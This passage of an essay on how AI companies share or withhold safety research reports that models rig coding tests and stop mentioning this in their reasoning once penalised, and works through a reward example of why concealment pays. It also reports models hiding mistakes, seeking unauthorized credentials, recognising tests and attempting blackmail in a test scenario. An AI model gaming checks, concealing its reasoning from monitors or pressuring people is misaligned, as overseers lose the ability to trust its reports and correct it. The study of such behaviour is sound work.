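Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have spent 1,683 more project-quarters on phase II trials, an increase of 3.7%, and that it led them to reallocate more than $2 billion. Terminations rose after a rival's announcement but not in the three quarters before it, which suggests that companies were learning from each other and that similar drugs weren't just failing for similar reasons. Companies with drugs in phase III, which had better evidence of their own, didn't react to phase II failures.

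Krieger can't tell whether companies were right to stop. Drugs with the same mechanism still differ in their chemistry, so some of the abandoned ones might have worked. As in the earlier probability model, one failure doesn't prove that an idea is unsound.

### When disclosure makes companies wait

Krieger assumed that companies wouldn't delay their trials to see how rivals fared, since every month of delay uses up patent protection. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found signs that companies do delay once they can count on seeing their rivals' results.

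A 2007 US law required companies to report the results of some trials, but regulators barely enforced it, and it exempted drugs that never won approval. A new rule ended that exemption in 2017. The share of completed phase II trials whose results were public within two years rose from 68% to 78%. For unsuccessful trials it rose from 60% to 75%, so the rule led companies to disclose many failures they had been keeping private.

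Development slowed at the same time. After the rule, the median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues use a small model to explain why a company can gain by waiting. Two companies are each considering a trial that costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns π if it does. With probability ρ the two drugs are bound to succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. A company that waits sees the other's result with probability α, and discounts its later earnings by a factor δ.

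Take p = 0.3, π = 10, c = 2, ρ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 as an illustration, and ignore competition for customers. Starting now is worth pπ − c = 1. Suppose that one company waits while the other goes ahead. If the other succeeds, the waiting company's own chance rises to ρ + (1 − ρ)p = 0.86, which makes its trial worth 8.6 − 2 = 6.6. If the other fails, its chance drops to (1 − ρ)p = 0.06, and it skips the trial. With certain disclosure, waiting is therefore worth

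δ × p × 6.6 = 0.9 × 0.3 × 6.6 ≈ 1.78

With no disclosure, it's worth only 0.9. Waiting becomes the better choice once α passes about 11%.

Some of this delay is beneficial. In the example, the two companies together earn 2 if both start at once and 2.78 if one waits, because the second company avoids a trial that would probably have failed. Disclosure is supposed to produce this saving, which appears in the data as a slowdown. Delay does harm if each company holds back hoping the other will go first, or if patients lose more from a late drug than the companies save. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, less than full disclosure is best for society.

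Their evidence comes mostly from comparing years before and after the rule, so rising costs or new trial methods could account for part of the slowdown. The slowdown also began in 2015 and 2016, after regulators had announced the rule but before it applied. Companies may have anticipated the rule, or there may already have been another cause. The pandemic doesn't explain the slowdown, since the pattern holds in data that end in March 2020.

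Two other comparisons make it more plausible that companies were waiting for others' results. Trials run by sponsors outside industry slowed much less, even though the share reported within two years rose from about 20% to about 60%. After 2017, companies also held back more when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, which is when waiting should be most attractive. This pattern was absent before the rule.

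The drug evidence is more consistent than it first appears. Krieger's data end in 2014, when companies could react to another company's failure but couldn't rely on hearing about it. Reliable disclosure gave them more to learn from, but also a reason to wait for others to run trials first.

### When disclosure narrows the search

Openness can weaken research through copying as well as waiting. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a field experiment on this, in which programmers competed to solve a problem in computational biology. In one version of the contest, competitors could see each other's solutions while it was running, and in another they saw them only at the end.

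Disclosure during the contest reduced both participation and effort, but average solutions were better because people could improve on the strongest code so far. Competitors who could see each other's work gathered around the approaches that were already doing well, while those working in secret experimented more widely. Because the organisers set the disclosure rules, this is clearer evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of years before and after a law. However, the contest was short and had a clear scoring system, which is rarely true of real research. Wen and colleagues' undirected AI agents, which also worked towards a clear score, clustered in much the same way.

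### Which findings carry over to AI safety

The laws on patents and drug trials made companies disclose, and the Bermuda Principles bound laboratories that depended on public grants, but AI companies mostly choose which safety research to share. The autonomous-vehicle industry may be a closer parallel, because its companies also compete to sell AI systems that can hurt people. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, workers in that industry described safety data as a competitive asset and said companies collect the same data repeatedly. The study doesn't measure how much work the companies repeat, but it suggests that a benefit to everyone isn't enough to make companies share safety research.

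The patent results are probably the hardest to apply to AI safety research. An inventor who published after 18 months kept a legal claim on the invention, whereas an AI company that publishes a safety technique usually lets its competitors use it immediately. The rise in research spending after the patent law is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would respond the same way to a similar rule. Universities and nonprofits have less to lose from disclosure. If they resemble non-industry drug trial sponsors, they could report much more without slowing down.

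Disclosure rules can also be too slow for AI research. The two Matryoshka autoencoder papers appeared a week apart, so a rule requiring publication after 18 months, or even three, could not have warned either team. Celera's customers paid millions for data that would be free in two years, and two years is a far longer time in AI than it was in genetics. To prevent overlap in AI safety, researchers would often have to share plans and half-finished results. Sharing of this kind narrowed the search in the programming contest, so the disclosure most likely to prevent duplication is also the most likely to lead everyone to try the same approach. Researchers could reduce this conflict by sharing what they're working on while keeping early scores to themselves, though nobody in these studies tested that.

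Krieger's finding on failures looks more promising, under some conditions. Drug companies learned from rivals' failures because they could tell which ones were relevant. Each trial has a stated disease, mechanism and outcome, and commercial databases track tens of thousands of drugs. AI safety has no comparable record, and a method that fails on one model may work on its successor. The savings also depend on how much work a repeat takes. A phase II trial takes years and hundreds of patients, while some interpretability experiments may be quicker to rerun than to find and read about. Failure reports should be most valuable for large training experiments, which few teams can afford to repeat.

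Williams's result probably applies to AI safety too, since it concerns work that people could see but not freely build on. If a company describes a safety method but tests it only on a private model, outsiders can read the paper but may be unable to check or extend the work. Her estimate of 20% to 30% is for genetics, and there's no reason to expect the same figure in AI. But it seems likely that restrictions also reduce later research in AI, and that a temporary restriction can leave a lasting gap.

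Waiting could do more damage in AI than in medicine. A drug company that delays its trial has nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas an AI company could keep releasing stronger models while it waits for a competitor to work out how to make them safe. This is a conjecture, since nobody has measured whether AI companies delay safety research this way. The damage would also depend on how well one company's safeguards work on another's models, which corresponds to ρ in the drug model.

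None of these studies deals with findings that are dangerous to publish. A rival that reads about a failed cancer drug might save money, but it can't use the report to hurt anyone. A published method for getting past a model's safeguards could be used to cause harm, which a count of citations or avoided trials would leave out. During the Second World War, the US patent office kept some dangerous inventions secret. Lück and colleagues cite a study of this programme by the economist Daniel Gross, who found that secrecy delayed later citations, at least temporarily. His finding gives some idea of how much withholding a dangerous finding hinders other researchers, but the harm it prevents would need a separate estimate.

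## How do safety researchers share their work in public?

Most AI safety researchers don't have to publish, so what becomes public depends largely on how much effort they are willing to make. A conference paper takes the most effort. Reviewers check it and academics read it, but it comes out months later. Putting the paper online first as a preprint removes the wait, though the author still has to write everything up and run the comparisons that reviewers will expect. A forum post can go up the day an experiment finishes, and readers can object within hours. Researchers can also post unfinished ideas and experiments that produced no useful results.

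Released code shows exactly what the author did, which a paper rarely does, but someone has to tidy the code first and answer questions about it afterwards. In a research agenda, researchers describe work that they think is worth doing and that nobody has done yet.

Company teams also post short research notes, which take less work than a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team asked readers of *Circuits Updates August 2024* (2024) to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It expected to publish more on some of the results and never to write papers about others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format and credited Anthropic's monthly updates. One of its early notes contained small investigations, replications and negative results that fell short of the team's standard for a paper. At the time, one of the team's two main goals was to scale sparse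 autoencoders to larger models. In March 2025, it explained in the same kind of note why it was setting sparse autoencoders aside.

### DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind therefore asked whether autoencoders could compete on a practical task. The task was to detect, from a model's internal activity, when a user was asking for something harmful. Some users hid the request behind a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

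The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which computes

w · x + b

where x is the internal activity and the weights w and b come from training on labelled examples. A high score means "harmful". The team compared this with a sparse probe, which adds up an autoencoder's feature strengths instead and may use only a few of them. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to latch onto accidents in the data.

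They trained both kinds on 4,046 examples, using a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained nasty text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

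In another test, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activity instead of the original. The probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that part of the reason is that the copy left out something relevant to harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this, which also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison a little unfair to autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also catch flaws like this.

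Smith and colleagues at DeepMind made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and guessed that the field had over-invested in them. They didn't think their own experiment alone justified this, since detecting harmful intent might just have been a bad choice of task. Similar tests by other teams at the same time persuaded them. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried many datasets and found that sparse probes rarely performed best. Others had got poor results on unlearning and on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. An Anthropic team found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse. The overlap between these projects was useful, but they weren't fully independent, because two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on the Kantamneni paper.

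The note took little work to produce, and the published text still contains a "TODO" to add a cross-reference. A reviewer would have caught this, but the review would have taken months.

The note's effect is harder to judge. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his DeepMind team had moved towards methods that it could test on safety problems in current models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025, so the note probably reflected that loss as much as it caused it. Work on autoencoders continued, and Smith and colleagues themselves thought the Matryoshka version had made real progress on the "elephant" fault. Krieger made a count for drug trials, but nobody has counted how many teams dropped a project after reading the note.

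Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an October 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire re-examines the assumption behind autoencoders, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. He concluded that a well-known neuron that responds to both fox faces and car fronts detects pointy objects. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that interpreting single neurons can give a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination.

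### Anthropic's shift of staff to safety work

Companies also announce where their effort is going. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported on a blog post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company had postponed training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

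Outsiders can learn something about a company's plans from an announcement like this, and Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to have that information. But the areas are so broad that it's less clear how outsiders should respond. For example, a university group working on monitoring can't tell whether Anthropic's new staff will work on the same problem.

Published research gives more detail but arrives later. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Other teams can build on the method once a study like that is published, but those already working on the same idea learn of it too late to avoid duplicating work.

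Some of Anthropic's research may become harder to see. The company planned to move more of it into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets from theft.

### Warnings about models' written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that a developer can ruin this method by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's models sometimes cheated on coding tasks and wrote out the plan beforehand. When the researchers penalised them for writing such plans, most of the cheating continued but the models stopped mentioning it.

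Suppose a model gets 1 point if its code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and rigging the tests always works. A monitor deducts 0.5 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions rigging. Honest work then earns 0.6 points on average, rigging the tests earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it, and rigging them without mentioning it earns 1. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the model learns to rig the tests and leave that out of its reasoning.

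In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, nonprofits, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint appeal for reading models' reasoning. Their argument is partly about how the models work. A model can do only so much computation between one word and the next, so on a hard enough problem it has to use the written text as working memory. On easier problems it may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to.

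They warned that developers could lose this window into models' reasoning by training on the reasoning directly or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words. Heavy training on results alone could also make the reasoning text less readable. They asked developers to measure how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. The paper mostly argued from earlier experiments, but it added a public agreement among employees of competing developers that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is worth protecting.

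Google then made the mistake by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning in one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on LessWrong, quotes the figures from the full report. The run was small and didn't feed into any product. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

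If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

OpenAI had reported the same effect nineteen months earlier, so in a sense Google duplicated a known result. It was still worth publishing, because it confirmed the effect at another company and measured it. It also shows that a warning about a mistake doesn't prevent a bug from causing it. Google's researchers knew about the danger, and Dragan herself had signed the joint paper. Other developers would benefit most from learning how the penalty reached the reasoning, since they could easily repeat the accident without noticing.

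OpenAI and several universities have since built a test for a related problem. The test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that measure how well a model can reshape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. A model that does this well could also hide things from a monitor. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, none of the first 13 models tested succeeded more than about 15.4% of the time. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at reshaping its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

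### Petri, a shared tool for testing behaviour

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source version of the AI agents it had spent about a year building to test other models. One model, the auditor, simulates a situation and exchanges messages with the model under test. A second, the judge, scores the conversation for deception, sycophancy and other faults. The first trials covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

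The best evidence that Petri saved another team some work is its use by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the release post, *Petri*, the institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later wrote that the institute had made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models will sabotage AI research. Both statements come from Anthropic, which made Petri, and neither shows what the institute would have done without it. The institute builds its own evaluation software and might have adapted that. Still, a government institute chose to rely on a company's tool for an important test, and most shared code is never used that way.

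Maintenance has taken continuing work. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Realism matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. The third version lets users change the auditor without changing the setup for the model under test. An add-on runs the tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use.

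In May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had passed development to an independent nonprofit with that version. The company wanted others to see the results as neutral, which is a reasonable concern because Petri tests Anthropic's own models as well as other companies'.

Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* shows what happens when researchers try to reproduce a result before its method is released. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user in a test, but hadn't yet published the details. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built their own version. They had Claude Sonnet write a first script, which Claude recognised as a test, partly because the fictional company was called "TechCorp". They changed the names, added dull emails about IT tickets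 and made the incriminating emails subtler, until the model's reasoning stopped mentioning a test.

Scale AI's results were notably different from Anthropic's, but its test used only text, whereas Anthropic's model operated a simulated desktop. Anthropic's instructions had also ruled out alternatives to blackmail more firmly. The rebuild therefore showed that the behaviour might depend on details of the scenario, but not which ones. If Scale AI had started from Anthropic's code, it could have changed one detail at a time.

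If everyone uses the same tool, though, they will all miss the problems it fails to detect. A model could pass Petri's tests at a company, a university and a government institute just because it has learned to recognise the scenarios.

### Research agendas and the Singapore Consensus

A research agenda can save researchers from repeating each other's thinking, even if it doesn't stop them from repeating experiments. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities including MIT and Harvard set out what the field didn't know. Smith and colleagues pointed readers to a section of it instead of writing their own list of the known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some of them had helped write the agenda, so this doesn't prove that researchers who weren't involved use it the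 same way.

The most ambitious attempt to set common priorities came from a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from the United States and China, and members of government safety institutes. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), divides technical safety research into assessing the risks a system poses, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Researchers who miss a fault at one stage may still catch it at another.

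The document also discusses topics on which competitors could cooperate without any of them losing much. Rival aircraft makers share safety information for similar reasons. Ways of measuring risk are a good candidate, since a better test for dangerous behaviour protects everyone without making a competitor's product more attractive.

The Consensus has some value simply because Chinese and American researchers agreed on its list, but it does little to prevent duplicated work. It doesn't assign problems to teams or record who is working on what, and its categories are so broad that almost any safety project fits one. A more specific list would have guided researchers better, but it might also have sent them all to the same few problems, as happened with the AI agents that worked without assigned directions. The volunteers who produce the annual field reviews do most of the tracking of who is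 working on what.

### Why public work can be hard to use

Google describes its training accident in a small part of its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Few researchers will read the whole report to find one result, so many depend on someone like Cheng to pull it out. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, read the report and welcomed its length, but complained that it often gave scores without explaining enough to make them meaningful. The report was also vague about the model's safeguards, to protect trade secrets. A reader can spend a day on such a document and still not learn enough to replicate anything in it.

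Another problem is that outside researchers can't exactly repeat experiments on private models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training could go on to misbehave in other, more serious ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recreated the experiment with open models and training tasks, because Anthropic's weren't available. The open models also learned to cheat, but they showed the wider misbehaviour in only some tests.

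This could mean that the original effect is fragile, or only that the open models and tasks were different. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the originals. In the rebuild, the team also discovered that when they added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. This matters for the earlier warnings because the penalty wasn't aimed at bad thoughts.

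Researchers get little reward for the work of reporting failures. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few papers had reported sparse autoencoders failing to help on practical tasks, even though the method had been popular for more than a year. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests why. They repeatedly got a promising result, looked for a stronger method to compare it with, and found that the advantage disappeared. This discouraged them because they had wanted autoencoders to win. If they had stopped looking for stronger methods a little earlier, they would have had a positive result, which is usually easier to publish.

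## Why do AI companies withhold research?

Unlike academics, researchers at AI companies usually need permission to publish, and over the past few years some of the largest companies have made permission harder to get. These companies mostly cite competition and safety. When a paper never appears, outsiders can rarely tell whether the company withheld it for one of these reasons or nobody had time to write it.

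### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, said that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It gave no commercial reason for publishing less.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It knew that some other teams could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

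AI researchers usually shared their trained models in 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of language researchers in academia as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May it published a larger version and gave selected partners the two largest. After nine months it released the full model's weights and code. By then other groups had released bigger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. One partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In another partner's survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version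 half the size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the original worry "misplaced", though he credited it with leading the company to its strategy of releasing systems gradually. A staged release can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at once, but the full model had been public for more than six years when he wrote this.

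During GPT-2's staged release, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers with papers at two leading conferences about what researchers should share (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Some 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. When asked what researchers must always share, 84% named a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% named the trained model. Few respondents, then, held an absolute rule against withholding a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, although on average they wanted to encourage researchers to share trained models.

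The survey answers of academics and company researchers didn't differ significantly, which suggests that working for a company had not yet changed people's views on openness. But only 17% of those contacted took part, and academics were more likely to reply. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it measured opinions about machine learning in general, three years before ChatGPT made the research commercially valuable.

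OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld details of how it was built, almost the reverse of what it had done with GPT-2. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Because it gave the two reasons together, it is unclear whether safety alone would have been enough. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, defended secrecy on safety grounds. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away.

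Google's reasons were more openly commercial. Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, reported in 2023 that Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in products. Google worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. By early 2024, leading companies were asking staff to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing altogether, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). A Stanford policy manager told Albergotti that the companies still published many papers, but fewer that explained how their best models worked.

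### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had again tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the story was based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy and said the aim was to protect the company's lead. Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication.

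According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the research reportedly held back included work in which Google's own models did worse than others, which would have been embarrassing to publish, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition with OpenAI doesn't fully explain withholding the second kind, since publishing a rival's faults should help Google. The company may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to keep OpenAI's researchers from publishing weaknesses in Google's models in response, but the accounts don't establish the reason.

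DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. Its publication record partly supports this. A month before the story, its interpretability team published the disappointing sparse autoencoder results, and in October 2026 Google disclosed its accident with a model's written reasoning. Neither made the company look especially good. The reported rules also covered generative AI research in general, so they don't show that DeepMind singled out safety work.

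DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of its secrecy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites hiring figures from the data company Zeki. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. Zeki thinks DeepMind's publication rules may have put off people who wanted to do open research. But the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned low morale, rivals' pay offers and the chance of shares in companies about to go public. OpenAI's ratio in 2025 was 5.7 to one, even though it had left the technical details out of its GPT-4 report, so openness can't be the main thing that attracts researchers.

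In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies as still withholding research they might once have shared. In the principles he published that April, Altman promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's operating principles but didn't mention publishing research, which the Charter had listed among the public goods OpenAI would provide.

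Companies have meanwhile disclosed more about what goes wrong. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had voluntarily described six previously unreported incidents, in which models hid mistakes and sought unauthorized credentials, among other things. The same week, Anthropic disclosed that Claude led 26% of its research and development, meaning that the model took a task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed it. Such disclosures help outsiders judge the danger, but they don't necessarily give other safety teams a way to fix the problems.

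The companies also want some control over what others publish about them. In autumn 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to limit outside evaluators' freedom to publish without approval because they feared losing trade secrets. This is difficult for evaluators, because the information a company considers secret is often what shows how dangerous a model is. Anthropic said evaluators chose their own methods and reached their own conclusions. OpenAI said it didn't insist on editing whole texts but usually removed confidential information.

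### Publication counts and transparency scores

The best available count of papers doesn't establish how much research companies are withholding. Strauss and colleagues collected generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

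Strauss and colleagues suggest that tighter rules may have caused this decline. But output also fell notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities have no commercial chatbots to protect, so something else must explain part of the decline. DeepMind was also shifting from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models, which would have left its staff less time for papers. The data end in March 2025, a month before the embargo became public.

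Safety and reliability papers made up about 17% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. (One of the paper's tables leaves safety papers out of the totals, which makes the shares look like 20% and 14%.) The companies' share was higher, as one would expect from the Charter. But Strauss and colleagues' broad definition of safety includes work on making a product more reliable. They also can't count the research that companies finished and kept private, which they would need to measure withholding.

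A breakdown of the papers by topic allows a rough test of whether companies avoid embarrassing subjects. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, a much smaller share of their work than the universities' 53. On accuracy, which includes made-up answers and coding errors, the companies published 24 and the universities 28. The companies published less than half as many papers overall, so they gave a larger share of their work to accuracy, even though inaccuracy is one of their products' best-known faults. Perhaps they publish on faults they expect to fix. The numbers are small, though, and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

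The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about themselves and their main models. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used, how it tested for risks and what people do with the model. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

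The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time. Much of the earlier rise also came from a new method, in which companies wrote reports for the index that disclosed new information.

Companies that the index scored in both years give a better comparison, although they too faced the harder test:

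| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very bad score but gain little from a very good one.

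A company can be transparent without sharing its research, or the reverse, so its transparency score is a poor guide to how much safety research it shares.

### Reasons to keep safety research private

It is harder to explain why companies withhold safety research, because they say they want everyone's AI to be safe. The most detailed attempt is *On closed-door AI safety research*, which uses the term "safety hoarding" for holding back important safety work for commercial gain. The essay treats hoarding as a possibility to investigate, and suggests that ordinary causes, such as a lack of time, probably explain most of what companies leave unpublished.

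One motive is reputation. A bank will want a chatbot that doesn't leak data or invent figures, and a company that knows how to prevent these failures can charge for it. If the company publishes its method, competitors can offer the same protection. A technique that stops a coding model from rigging its tests makes the product more useful as well as safer, so the company has the same reason to keep it secret as any other improvement.

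A company might also hold research back because it expects stricter laws. Suppose developers will soon have to prove that their models can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A company that already has a method for proving this can keep selling while its competitors catch up. If it waits to publish, a competitor may find the method independently and get the credit. According to the essay, a company might still wait, because the work would attract more attention once the public cared more about safety.

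Some findings are embarrassing because they are expensive to act on. A company might discover that having a second model check every reply would prevent most dangerous answers but double its running costs. If it publishes this, critics will ask why it doesn't use the method, which nobody outside the company would otherwise know was an option. Disclosing a problem that has no solution yet can look even worse, particularly if the problem is that AI might escape human control.

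Hiding a known danger can also badly hurt the company. The essay cites General Motors, which knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. It recalled the cars about ten years later, paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government. The comparison is loose, because General Motors concealed a defect in cars it had already sold, whereas an unpublished research result may not concern any product. But it shows why a company's lawyers might see reasons for disclosure as well as for secrecy.

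Companies also withhold research for ordinary reasons. Preparing a good paper takes weeks that a safety team could spend on the next model, and companies tend to prioritize work that improves their own products. Much safety work is also engineering. A team may improve a filter by making forty small changes, none of them new enough for a paper, though knowing all forty would save another team months.

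Some research is dangerous to publish. The clearest case is a working method for getting past the safeguards of a model still in use. Some safety methods might also help others build more capable systems. Models trained on papers describing how AI systems deceive people may become more likely to behave that way, though it is unclear whether this risk outweighs the benefits of publishing. Preliminary results can also cause a false alarm, which may justify a short delay while the team checks them.

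These reasons often apply to the same piece of work. A method that prevents cheating on coding tests might be commercially valuable, useful for building stronger models and tedious to write up. A company may cite a real danger in publishing it but withhold it for another reason.

### What employees say

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. He had seen more work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than on AI seeking power. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had published most of its research on existential risk. These accounts can both be true if the unpublished work is mainly on practical risks.

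Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI discourages publication. Gao said he had never met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to existential risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects. Gao accepted that his experience might be unusual, because he is more willing than most people to ignore incentives, and said he had heard from people he trusted that others had probably been blocked. He thought the larger problem was that OpenAI rewarded people for getting safeguards into products and gave them little credit for papers.

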